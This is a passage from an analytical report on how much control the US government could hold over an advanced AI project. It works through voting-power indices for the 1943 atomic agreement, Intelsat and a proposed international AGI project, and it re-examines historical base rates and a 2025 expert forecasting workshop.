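Several of these scores are debatable. Both half-points for directing come from conditions, so someone who counts only orders would replace them with zeros, and the directing average would fall to 0. Someone who scores the order's legal scope instead of its practical effect would give only ½ for blocking deployment, since Americans could lawfully have kept their access. The blocking average would then be 0.25. These disagreements are much narrower than one about whether the government "controlled" Anthropic in June, and a written rule can settle each of them.

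The averages weight all eight decisions equally, so they have the same problem as the half-of-decisions test. The separate rows are more useful. Someone worried about a dangerous release would look at the deployment row, where the government could block a release completely, while someone worried about a dangerous training run would look at the second and third rows, where the directive gave the government no control.

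The rule also has to state whether it measures power held or power used. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the government was no longer blocking anything, so a score for power used would fall to zero. But Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, so a score for power held would hardly change. The department would then be in the same position as the president in the earlier example, who can halt a training run but never does.

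A forecaster can then turn individual rows into yes-or-no questions. Will a US agency order a developer to withdraw a released model before the end of 2028? Will an agency order a developer to begin a training run the developer had not planned? Will an agency receive a copy of a leading model's weights with no contractual limits on lawful use? Forecasters can use the 2026 events as evidence for the first question, but those events include no example of the second.

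It is also possible to forecast the overall score. If each decision i has weight wᵢ, and the government will gain full power over it with probability pᵢ and otherwise none, the expected score is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

This holds even if the decisions are linked, but links do affect the chance of crossing a threshold. Take two equally weighted decisions, with a 30% chance that the government gains each. The expected score is 0.3 whether or not they are linked. If they are independent, the government has a 51% chance of gaining at least one and so scoring at least 0.5. If it always gains both or neither, that chance is only 30%. Independence is probably a poor assumption, because a crisis that leads a government to license training runs may also lead it to restrict releases. Forecasters who want a probability of "control" from a scorecard therefore have to estimate how likely the measures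 are to occur together, as well as how likely each one is.

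## Several countries: when a share of the votes is not a share of control

When several governments share a project, they may well settle its important decisions by voting on a board. If the United States has 40% of the votes, it can have most of the voting power, a third of it or none at all, depending on how the other members divide the remaining 60% and how many votes a decision needs. So we can't apply the half-of-decisions test by crediting the United States with 0.4 of every decision the board takes and comparing the total with 0.5.

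### Measuring voting power

The Banzhaf index, which takes its name from the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote makes the difference. Call any set of members who vote yes a coalition. It wins if it has enough votes and loses otherwise. A member is decisive when its vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. To find the index, go through every possible coalition, count the cases in which each member is decisive, and divide by the total for all members. If member i is decisive sᵢ times, its index is

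Bᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose A has 50% of the votes, B has 30% and C has 20%, and a decision needs more than 50%. The winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is decisive in all three coalitions, B only in the coalition of A and B, and C only in the coalition of A and C. A accounts for three of these five cases, so it has 60% of the power. B and C have 20% each, although B has one and a half times as many votes as C.

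| Votes of A, B and C | Winning coalitions | Times decisive | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 / 30 | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 2, 2, 2 | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | AB, AC, ABC | 3, 1, 1 | 60% / 20% / 20% |
| 51 / 29 / 20 | A, AB, AC, ABC | 4, 0, 0 | 100% / 0% / 0% |

In the first row, any two members can pass a decision, so all three have equal power. The same is true whenever three members each hold less than half of the votes. A government that negotiates its share up from 40% to 49% therefore gains no voting power, but at 51% it controls every decision.

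The member with exactly 50% can block every proposal, because passing one requires more than 50% and B and C together have only 50%. But it can't pass a proposal alone. On Coleman's measures, its power to prevent action is 1 and its power to initiate action is 3/5. Under the half-of-decisions test, this member would have control, as would both partners in an equal venture. If control requires the power to direct, however, the member doesn't have it until it gets one more vote.

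The earlier directing and blocking scores can handle this without an index. For a decision that goes to a vote, a government gets full directing credit only if it can pass the decision alone, and full blocking credit if the decision can't pass without it. The index is most useful for boards with many members, where no member can pass or block a decision alone.

### The atomic project of 1943

In August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool American and British work on the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, set up a six-member Combined Policy Committee with three Americans (Vannevar Bush, James Conant and the Secretary of War), two Britons and one Canadian.

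The United States had exactly half the seats, but the agreement contains no voting rule, so the index depends on which rule one assumes.

| Assumed rule | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the six members, each country voting together | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| All three countries must agree | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The United States and Britain must agree | 50% | 50% | 0% |

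The last row probably fits best, because the committee worked under the control of "the respective Governments" and only the American and British leaders approved the agreement. But the text doesn't rule out the other rows, and a forecaster who only counted seats would be guessing which one applies.

In any case, the US Army ran the project, not the committee. The committee's tasks were to agree on the programme of work in the two countries, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and plant, and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. The US State Department's *Use of atomic weapons in the war against Japan* lists Leslie Groves as Commanding General of the Manhattan District Project, writing to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Stimson also chaired the committee, but Groves was not a member and attended its meeting of 4 July 1945 by invitation.

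The most important decision, whether to use the weapon, followed yet another rule. Neither country could use it against third parties, or give them information about it, without the other's consent. At the July meeting, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), Field Marshal Wilson reported that the British government agreed to its use against Japan. The United States therefore got the consent it had promised to seek, but the minutes can't show what it would have done if Britain had refused. The agreement gave Britain no physical means of stopping American forces from using a finished bomb.

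Britain had weaker rights to technical information and postwar commercial benefits. The two countries were to exchange scientific research fully, but they would share information about building and running large plants only under special arrangements approved by the committee. The US President would set the terms on which the two countries shared any commercial advantages after the war, and Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the President considered fair.

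The four definitions give different answers about whether the US government controlled this project:

| Definition | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the important decisions | Yes | The United States ran most of the work and shared the decision on use |
| Start, stop and acquire | Yes or no | It could start and stop its own work and held the bombs, but needed consent to use them |
| Ownership and formal rights | Partly | It ran the plants, while use of the weapon was closer to what accountants call joint control |
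| Matter of degree | Mostly | It had nearly all of the directing power, and Britain had blocking power over use and disclosure |

Read strictly, the start-stop-and-acquire test implies that the US government did not "lead" the project, because the British veto meant it could not use the bomb as it saw fit. This is a strange result, since the US government paid for most of the project, managed it and took the product. Ignoring the veto would avoid this result, but the veto covered the use of the bomb, which was the project's purpose. It seems better to say that the United States controlled the building of the bomb and shared formal control of its use. The veto ended with the agreement in January 1948, but the United States still had the plants.

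### Intelsat and the votes beyond 61%

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system, is a better case for the index because its founders wrote down detailed voting rules. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the 1964 rules. Each member paid a fixed percentage of the costs, owned the same percentage of the satellites and had the same percentage of the votes. The American member had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

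These percentages came from estimates of international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that very long domestic calls counted as well, which raised the American figure because of places such as Hawaii and Guam. (The same history puts the American share at 60.1%, but the treaty's own list has 61.0%, and only that figure fits the rest of the design. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. A share of 61% would then fall to 50.6%, still a majority, while 60.1% would fall to 49.9%.)

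Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the American member could pass them alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own share by at least 12.5 percentage points, which in practice meant the American votes plus 12.5 points from others. These included decisions on the type of satellite, the main parts of the budget, large contracts, launches and the prices that users paid. If the committee failed to decide within 60 days, the 12.5 points fell to 8.5 for some of the fourteen when they concerned the first satellites and basic global coverage.

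Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, and the European members had 30.5%. If each of these groups votes as a bloc, the index comes out like this:

| Kind of decision | Votes needed beyond the American 61% | American member | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One of the fourteen | 12.5 points | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Some of the fourteen, after 60 days | 8.5 points | 60% | 20% | 20% |

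The American member's 61% of the votes therefore gave it between half and all of the voting power. For the first 60 days, a united Europe could block any of the fourteen. After that, on the matters where the requirement fell, the American member could get the votes it needed from Canada, Australia and Japan instead.

The blocs are a simplification, because the Europeans negotiated as a bloc, according to Forethought, but didn't have to vote as one. If every member large enough for its own seat votes separately and the ten smallest share a representative, the American index on the fourteen matters is about 54% and Britain's is about 10%.

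New members changed the balance even though the rules stayed the same. If newcomers had taken their full 17%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan would have fallen to about 7.1%, no longer enough to meet the lower requirement. Europe would have had about 25.3% and lost its joint veto, because the newcomers alone could have supplied the 12.5 points the Americans needed.

A meeting was also valid only if the members present together had at least 8.5 points more than the largest member, so the American member couldn't make even an ordinary decision if every other member was absent. An index calculated from the majority rule alone leaves out this requirement. The omission may not matter much, since the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but members who know they could lose a vote have a reason to compromise beforehand.

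The American member accepted weaker rules later. It had gained a quick agreement on favourable terms in 1964 by promising to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Its voting rules are in JAXA's *Article IX*, a copy published by Japan's space agency. No representative on the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other representatives shared any excess equally. An important decision could pass in either of two ways:

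- At least four representatives voted for it, with at least two-thirds of the votes between them.
- All the representatives except at most three voted for it, however few votes they had.

A member with 40% of the votes can block the two-thirds route, because the others have only 60%. But they can overrule it by the other route unless at least three more representatives join it in opposition. Suppose the board has twenty representatives, about the number the agreement aimed for, and the other nineteen split their 60% equally. The American index is then about 30%, and each of the others has an index of about 3.7%.

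### Was Comsat the US government?

The American member that cast those votes was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, rather than the US government itself. COMSAT (1978) describes it as a privately owned corporation with a mandate from a 1962 Act of Congress. The 1964 agreement allowed each government to sign for itself or to name a public or private body to do so. France signed as a government, while Japan named a company. Each country's own law governed the relationship between the government and the body it named, so the agreement shows how many votes Comsat had but not who could tell Comsat how to use them.

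On the third view, which looks at ownership and formal rights, the US government probably didn't control Comsat. Telecommunications companies owned half the shares and the general public owned the other half. The US President appointed three of the fifteen directors, while six represented the companies and six represented the public.

The President scores slightly higher on the index. Suppose Comsat's board decided by simple majority and each of these groups voted together. Any two groups would have at least nine of the fifteen votes, so each group would have a third of the power, even though the President's directors held only a fifth of the seats. If all fifteen directors voted independently, the President's three would have a fifth of the power between them. In both cases, they would need other directors' votes to pass any decision.

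Other evidence supports treating Comsat as an arm of the government. The government created the company and set its purpose by law, partly to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a system that would have served mainly rich countries. According to Forethought, the government also pushed successfully for satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on the Earth, when AT&T had been working on a different type. The government had a monopoly on rockets, so Comsat would have needed its help to launch a satellite even if it had held every vote on the committee. The agreement left the basic cost of developing rockets out of the shared budget, and members did not have to share inventions connected with rockets.

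Comsat had considerable power that didn't depend on votes. As manager, it drew up budgets, recommended the type of satellite, chose most contractors and operated the system. The committee set general policy and had to approve any contract above $500,000. It could reject Comsat's proposals, but it may have struggled to write better ones, because Comsat had the staff and did the planning. Under the permanent agreement, Comsat lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

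Neither 61% nor 0% is therefore the right figure for the US government's share of control. Comsat's committee votes should count as the government's on matters where the government could instruct the company, and as a private firm's on all others. The rockets should be listed separately as government blocking power, however Comsat is classified.

### Forethought's plan for an Intelsat for AGI

The proposal for an international AGI project described earlier is modeled on Intelsat. Forethought wants other countries to have real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States can "call the shots day to day". The United States would have 52% of the votes because it would hold 52% of the equity. The eight other founding countries would share 15% of the equity, and another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, which roughly means those that don't attack members or train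 large models without permission. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could own equity but couldn't vote.

The list of major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, includes:

- which company to hire to develop the AI;
- limits on the model's constitution, for example to prevent loyalty to one country or person;
- when to deploy a model or release its weights;
- whether to transfer intellectual property to a private company;
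- who may join, and which outside countries are in good standing;
- changes to the treaty, and its enforcement.

Everything else needs only a simple majority. The United States could therefore apparently set the budget and decide on hiring alone, as well as start training runs, although the project would have to follow a safety policy passed with two-thirds of the votes. This would give the United States more control than it had in 1964, when it needed allied support for the main parts of the budget.

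The United States might also decide what its partners could do on their own. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and granting it isn't on the list of major decisions. Under a literal reading, the United States could refuse permission to Britain and grant it to itself.

The two-thirds rule is a weaker check than it looks, because Forethought doesn't explain how to treat equity whose owners can't vote. If that equity drops out of the count, the American share of the votes rises:

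| Who votes besides the nine founders | Equity with votes | American share of votes | Two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% | 78% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing, with the reserved 10% | 77% | 68% | Yes |
| Countries that have bought all of the 23% | 90% | 58% | No |
| Both groups | 100% | 52% | No |

The United States could pass every major decision alone until at least 11 percentage points of voting equity had gone to countries other than the founders. The opposite reading, in which a major decision needs two-thirds of all the equity, is almost as awkward. If only the founders can vote, they hold 67% in total, just above the 66.7% they need. If the eight smaller founders share their 15% equally, any one of them can block any major decision.

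Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding countries to agree to a major decision, which would prevent the United States from acting alone. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this requirement out. The table shows how much the omission matters at a stage when only the founders vote and the count ignores all other equity.

| What is to happen | What it needs | American index |
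|---|---|---|
| An ordinary decision | More than half of the votes | 100% |
| A major decision under the draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | 100% |
| A major decision under the summary | Two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders | 25% |
| Decrypting the model weights | Six of the nine founders | 11% |
| Keeping the data centres running | No founder uses its kill switch | 11% |

In the third row, every winning coalition contains the United States and at least five of the eight other founders. There are 93 such coalitions, and the United States is decisive in all of them. Each other founder is decisive in 35, so the American index is 93/(93 + 8 × 35), or about 25%. The United States still has a complete veto in this row, which is easy to miss when the index is this low.

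The rule for decrypting weights gives the United States no veto, since six of its eight partners could decrypt them without it. Those six would have no right to deploy or release the model without the American votes, but they might be able to. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so the six could have both the weights and the machines to run them. The United States could respond with its own kill switch, if the switch still worked.

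Splitting up the weights also protects a stored model better than one in use. A data centre needs the weights in usable form while it runs the model, so a government that seized the building then might get them. The kill switches are partly meant to guard against this, but Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* acknowledges that the United States might not accept them. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. A founder with 3% of the chips could then stop only 3% of the computing power, and the United States could keep running its half.

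Forethought presents the plan as a rough sketch and expects many of its details to be wrong, but the gaps in the voting rules are worth fixing early. Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. America's partners in Intelsat could wait for better terms because satellites would still be important a decade later. If AGI leads quickly to much more powerful systems, the partners in this project might get better terms only after the United States has made the important decisions.

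### Reading votes alongside other powers

These cases show that a government's control of a shared project depends on more than its percentage of the votes. It also depends on which matters require a larger majority, who has a veto, who holds a usable copy of the weights and where the computers are.

Votes and vetoes decide what happens while the partners want to keep the agreement, but who holds the weights and machines matters more if one of them is ready to break it. Britain's veto over the atomic bomb depended on the agreement being kept, whereas the American monopoly on rockets was a physical advantage that no vote in Intelsat could remove. For each important decision, a forecaster should therefore record who would prevail if everyone followed the rules and who would prevail if the most powerful partner stopped following them. Forethought's plan uses kill switches and split weights to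 try to make the two answers the same.

The index can help only with the first answer. Even there, like Coleman's measures, it makes the strong assumption that every coalition is equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin. In the Intelsat example with twenty representatives, the nineteen others can overrule the American member if at least seventeen of them vote yes. With coin tosses, the chance of that is about one in 2,700, so the index treats the American veto as almost complete. But the others would be most likely to try to overrule the Americans when nearly all of them disagreed with the American position, and then seventeen votes might be easy to find.

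Real governments also have lasting alliances. Australia may be far more likely to vote with the United States than against it, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. It is probably more honest to report a range of index values, calculated under different assumptions about who votes together, than to replace the coin tosses with probabilities based on past votes. A project that doesn't exist yet has no voting record, and records from other organisations may be a poor guide.

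## Which stage counts, and how the choice changes the historical record

Finished projects have a record, but what it shows about government control depends on which date one looks at. This came up in the comments under Luise's 2024 study of how often the US government had controlled important innovations, where a reader objected to two of the codes. Luise had given the aeroplane a 0, meaning no US government control, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. Luise had also given the decoding of the human genome a 0, although the reader pointed out that the US government had started the Human Genome Project, paid for most of it and directed it.

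Luise replied that the codes were approximate and that nearly all came from earlier research by Bill Anderson-Samways, who had given a reason for each. He had based the aeroplane's code on its inventors, the Wright brothers, who had no connection with the government at the time. The reader answered that on this approach AI couldn't count as government-controlled either, because McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt had invented neural networks with minimal government involvement.

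The US Navy helped pay for Rosenblatt's work in the 1950s, which weakens the example. But its point is sound, because knowing who invented neural networks tells us very little about who would decide to release the first AGI. Luise's defence was that it may be reasonable for the historical data to mix different stages, because nobody knows which step will be crucial for AGI. It might be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods. Mixing stages would be fine if governments controlled technologies about equally often at every stage, but the disputed cases suggest that they don't.

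### The aeroplane at different dates

In December 1903 the Wright brothers flew a machine that they had designed and paid for themselves. The US government could neither direct their work nor block it, so their project scores 0 on any definition. Nine days earlier, a rival machine built by Samuel Langley with $50,000 from the War Department had crashed into the Potomac. If Langley's machine had flown, a coder who follows the inventor would have had a good case for a score close to 1, even though the government's aviation policy would have been the same.

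The Wrights' first machine made four short flights and never flew again, so one could instead date the technology to the first aeroplane a customer could put to use, such as the one the US Army bought from the Wrights in 1909. The Army had published its requirements for speed and range, and it tested the machine before paying $30,000 for it. It then owned the aeroplane and could use it freely. But the Wrights had settled most of the design and could sell to other customers, so half a point for the government seems about right.

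By 1943 the government was ordering nearly all the aircraft that American factories built. It had financed many of the factories, it allocated the aluminium, and it decided where the finished aircraft went. The manufacturers still did much of the engineering, but the government would easily pass the half-of-decisions test and would probably pass the start-stop-and-acquire test too.

Even "mass production" doesn't settle the date. In 1960 American firms were building jet airliners in large numbers for private airlines. The manufacturers and airlines decided what to build and buy, while the government mainly had blocking power, because it could refuse to certify an unsafe aircraft. A coder who chose that year would again give a score near 0.

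A government can also matter a great deal to a technology without controlling it. The economist Vernon Ruttan counted aircraft, computers and the internet among six general-purpose technologies that American military spending helped to develop. He thought the commercial versions would mostly have arrived without that spending, with nuclear power as an exception. His judgement is about what the government caused, so a coder can't use it to determine who made the decisions.

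### The computer and the human genome

Luise codes the computer as 0.33 and dates it to 1943. The code is a fraction because several actors developed the computer under different arrangements. One could get a third, for example, by weighting three early machines equally. John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry built one at Iowa State College with college and charitable money. Another was Colossus, which the British government used for codebreaking. The third was ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army. Only ENIAC would count towards US government control.

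If invention is the stage that counts, and Iowa State gets the credit for it, the US government gets 0. ENIAC has a better claim to be the first working general-purpose electronic computer. The Army ordered it in 1943, paid for it and received it, so ENIAC probably passes the start-stop-and-acquire test. It is less clear whether it passes the half-of-decisions test, because the engineers proposed the machine and chose most of its design. By the 1960s, IBM and its competitors were selling thousands of computers to businesses, and the government was a large customer with little say over the product.

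The Human Genome Project relied on a method of reading DNA that Frederick Sanger's group in Cambridge, England, published in 1977. The US government had no control over that work. The project formally began in 1990 under two US agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, and finished in 2003. Laboratories in five other countries took part, and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for roughly a third of the sequencing. A private company, Celera, produced a rival draft. Even so, the US government probably controlled at least half of the important decisions in the public project, so the reader's objection to the 0 seems right. Since the project ended, private firms have sold most of the machines that made sequencing cheap.

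The table gives each stage a rough code. A ½ means the government controlled a large share of the decisions, but perhaps less than half.

| Technology | Invention | First usable version | Mass production or wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0 (Wright brothers, 1903) | ½ (Army purchase, 1909) | 1 (Second World War) |
| Computer | 0 (Iowa State, about 1940) | 1 (ENIAC, 1945) | 0 (commercial computers, 1960s) |
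| Human genome | 0 (British method, 1977) | 1 (public project, 2003) | 0 (commercial sequencing) |
| **Average** | **0** | **0.83** | **0.33** |

Someone could fairly give ENIAC ½, which would lower the middle average to 0.67. People also argue about all three cases, so the averages aren't an estimate of anything. But the same three technologies can give a rate of government control of 0%, 33% or 83%, with no change in the definition.

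The middle column seems the most relevant to AI, because both definitions cover building the system and not discovering the science behind it.

The historical record for AI would look different if we counted an earlier stage. Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* notes that deep learning and reinforcement learning, two of the main techniques behind current systems, came out of federally funded university laboratories before the private sector took over. It describes a similar history for the internet, which two US agencies funded before it became commercial. But this kind of funding is a weak form of control, because an agency can refuse to renew a grant but rarely tells researchers what to do with their results.

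### Luise's data

Luise's set covers 1886 to 2023 and has 27.5 cases, so at least one entry must count as only part of a case. The cases come from three groups: general-purpose technologies, which have many uses across the economy; ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build; and dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Cases of US government control add up to 7.7.

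| Group | Cases | Under US government control | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During the world wars or the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| In other years | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Costly projects | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Other projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

A project counts as costly if it took a share of American GDP that would be worth more than a billion dollars today. Luise suggests giving costly projects three times as much weight because AI development is expensive. This raises the overall rate from 28% to 31%.

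Luise calls these figures exploratory, which is fair given how few cases there are. If two of the peacetime codes changed from 0 to 1, the peacetime rate would rise to 36% and the difference between war and peace would disappear. The wartime group also covers most of the years from 1914 to the end of the Cold War, so other features of that period could explain part of the difference.

Changing either of the two disputed codes to 1 raises the overall rate to 32%, and changing both raises it to 35%. The Human Genome Project cost the equivalent of about $400 million a year for 13 years, so it is probably one of the eight costly projects. If so, changing its code to 1 would raise their rate from 38% to 50%.

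Dating the aeroplane to its wartime production would also move it from the peacetime group to the wartime group. The wartime rate would rise from 35% to 39%, because that group gains a government-controlled case. The peacetime rate would rise from 19% to 21%, because that group loses a case that the government didn't control.

Luise also estimates that contractors completed 22% of the government-controlled innovations, or 1.67 out of 7.71. Government employees completed the rest, so in most cases no outside firm could immediately have produced the finished technology. The 22% figure depends on who counts as a government employee. Luise includes everyone on the Manhattan Project, despite their other affiliations, but treats the people who built ENIAC under a military contract as academics. Anderson-Samways and Delaney differ from Luise mainly in how they classify projects. They describe the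 Manhattan Project as a model for a government-led consortium, and they find that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government-led project.

### Fractions and a yes-or-no threshold

Luise's 28% is a sum of fractions divided by the number of cases. It is therefore an average amount of control, which can differ from the share of cases that reach the 50% threshold. Luise prints five of the codes as an example:

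| Technology | Year | Code | At least half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 1886 | 0 | No |
| Computer | 1943 | 0.33 | No |
| Laser | 1960 | 0 | No |
| First synthetic virus | 2002 | 1 | Yes |
| First synthetic bacterial genome | 2010 | 0 | No |

The codes for the five cases add up to 1.33, so the average is 27%. Only one of the five, or 20%, reaches the threshold. If three more technologies had the same code as the computer, they would add a full point to the total even though the government controlled none of them.

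A total of 7.7 could mean that no cases reach the threshold (if every code were 0.28) or that as many as 15 do (if 15 codes were just over ½ and the others were 0). The actual difference between the total and the count is probably much smaller, since most of the codes seem to be 0 or 1. But a forecaster with a yes-or-no question should count the cases that reach the threshold rather than add up fractional codes.

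It's also unclear what a fraction measures. A code of 0.33 might mean that the government made a third of the decisions in one project, in which case it didn't control that project. It might mean that the government fully controlled one of three projects that contributed to the technology. Or a coder might write 0.33 to express doubt about whether a case was a 0 or a 1. Luise's explanation is closest to the second meaning, but only the first fits the half-of-decisions test.

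### The workshop's 35 American innovations

Anderson-Samways and Delaney showed their workshop participants a different set of cases, 35 innovations from the United States. They sorted these into five reference classes and asked whether a government-led project had built and acquired each one.

The percentages in the table are theirs. Very small numbers of cases could produce these percentages, and the third column gives the smallest such counts.

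| Reference class | Government-led | Smallest counts that fit | Effect of changing one code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | 2 of 5 | 20 points |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | 5 of 8 | 13 points |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | 4 of 7 | 14 points |
| Megaprojects | 78% | 7 of 9 | 11 points |
| Past AI systems | 23% | 3 of 13 | 8 points |

These counts add up to 42, so if they are right, several of the 35 innovations appear in more than one class. That is plausible, because the atomic bomb, for example, was both a dual-use technology and a megaproject.

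The first count takes its cases from a list of 24 general-purpose technologies by the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed everything from before the industrial revolution and nine later technologies that they considered international, such as electricity and the railway. This leaves the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, the internet and biotechnology. With only five cases, choosing a different stage for the aeroplane would change the rate by 20 percentage points.

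The megaprojects class has the highest rate, more than twice Luise's 38% for costly projects. This is partly because a megaproject had to cost more than 0.1% of American GDP, and few private firms have ever been able to spend that much on one project. That threshold would be roughly $30 billion today, about thirty times Luise's minimum. The AI class covers American systems with more than 1,000 citations that the research organisation Epoch AI considers historically significant, and private companies built most of them.

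Anderson-Samways and Delaney also gave participants a tool that let them combine the classes with their own weights. With equal weights, it gives a 59% chance that a government-led project builds and acquires an AIR-10 system. The 90% interval runs from 21% to 88%, so other considerations could change the estimate a lot.

Most of the government-led projects were military. A simple average across the classes suggests that the military or an intelligence agency controlled 77% of them, although participants didn't see this figure during the workshop.

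### Worldwide inventions and American inventions

Luise's 28% and the workshop's higher figures have different denominators as well as different definitions, so the definitions alone may not explain the whole gap. Luise counts inventions from the whole world, including the automobile, which came from Germany, where the US government could hardly have controlled it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney count only American inventions and exclude projects that involved several countries.

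If the US government controls only technologies made at least partly in the United States, the worldwide rate is

worldwide rate = share of inventions that are American × rate among American inventions

If 60% of Luise's cases were American, there would be 16.5 American cases, and the government's 7.7 would be about 47% of them. The rate would rise from 28% with no change in the definition or in how any case was coded.

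The 60% is only an illustration, but some of the effect is visible in the actual lists. The later study excluded at least five of the technologies in Luise's set as not purely American: the automobile, the human genome, nanotechnology, protein design and the Standard Model of particle physics. If all five were coded 0, removing them would raise Luise's rate from 28% to 34%.

One can also do the reverse and put the removed cases back into the later study. If one uses the smallest counts and assumes that the US government led none of the removed projects, the rate falls from 40% to 14% for general-purpose technologies, from 63% to 33% for ambitious projects, and from 57% to 29% for dual-use technologies.

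Luise used these same three classes, so it makes sense to pool them for a comparison and leave out megaprojects and past AI systems. A technology in two classes then counts twice.

| Definition | Worldwide | American only |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the decisions | 28% (Luise's figure) | 47% (if 60% of the cases were American) |
| Start, stop and acquire | 26% (11 of 43, with removed cases restored) | 55% (11 of 20) |

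Figures in the same row differ in their denominator, while those in the same column differ mainly in their definition. On these numbers, the denominator explains most of the gap. The differences within each column are small and point in opposite directions.

These figures support only weak conclusions. If half of Luise's cases were American instead of 60%, the top right figure would be 56% and the difference in that column would almost vanish. If 70% were American, it would be 40%, and government control would seem much more common under the second definition than under the first. That would be odd for a definition its authors call stringent, although a project can pass the second test and fail the first. The restored cases also include the steam engine and other technologies older than anything in Luise's set, which lowers the bottom left figure. To measure the effect of the definitions,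 someone would have to apply both to the same list.

Both denominators are reasonable because the two studies asked different questions. Luise wanted to know whether the US government would control the first AGI wherever it came from, so a worldwide list is suitable. The workshop asked its question on the assumption that the system would first appear in the United States, so an American list is suitable. Using one study's rate to answer the other's question would be a mistake.

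We also can't use either set to confirm the other, because Anderson-Samways supplied nearly all of Luise's codes and co-wrote *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. If he tended to read ambiguous cases in a particular way, both sets would probably share the bias.

### How to code the cases better

A better dataset would give each technology separate codes for its invention, its first usable version and its wide use, each with a date. Luise suggested something similar in reply to the objection, along with weights for how much each stage might matter for AGI, but had too little time to do it. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the codes in the earlier table would give the aeroplane 0.5 and the computer and the human genome 0.6 each. Someone who expected a scientific breakthrough to be the crucial step could put most of the weight on invention and get scores close to 0. Publishing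 the separate codes is important because it lets readers choose their own weights.

Very broad entries would need to be split up or left out. The reader who started the dispute also noticed that "nanotechnology" is in the same list as one specific experiment on a virus. It's hard to date the invention of a whole field, let alone say who controlled it.

Joint projects should stay in the data because we could learn the most about shared control from them, even though dropping them makes the American list tidier. The Human Genome Project, for example, has a 0 in one dataset and is missing from the other. The rule against multinational projects also seems to have been hard to apply consistently, because the atomic bomb is in the American set even though Britain and Canada took part. A column for each participating country would solve this, because anyone who needed an American rate could select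 the cases with American involvement.

At least two people should code every case without seeing each other's answers. Simple agreement between them can be misleading, because two coders who both answer "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people code 30 innovations and agree on 24 of them, or 80%. If each answers "yes" nine times, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), and kappa is about 0.52. That is only moderate agreement, much less impressive than 80% sounds. The six cases on which they disagreed could move the rate of government control anywhere between 20% and 40%, and it would be more honest to report that range than a single base rate.

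## How the definition changes forecasts about advanced AI

Forecasters may end up far from the base rate they start with. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's historical cases, weighted equally, gave a 59% chance that a US-government-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10 system. People who saw those cases at the pair's 2025 workshop gave an average of 34%. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a government project about a 10% chance of developing the first AGI. Some of the gap may be disagreement about the future, but the three figures are also answers to different questions.

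### The 2025 workshop

For the workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 possible participants and invited 26. Eleven came, six of them forecasters and five policy experts. The experts' past employers included the Department of Defense, the CIA, a national laboratory and two large AI companies.

The procedure was a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see each other's answers and then revise their own. Participants had some training in giving probabilities, went through the definitions, and wrote down their forecasts and reasons without seeing anyone else's. Next they saw all the answers under pseudonyms, looked at the historical data, discussed their disagreements and gave final forecasts. They didn't have to reach a consensus, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney thought would give a false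 sense of certainty.

The main question asked participants to imagine that AIR-10 is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035, and to give the probability that a US-government-led project builds and acquires it. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The split between the five forms was:

| Form of project | Average forecast | A reason participants gave |
|---|---|---|
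| Government-led consortium | 14% | The government won't want to pick one winner |
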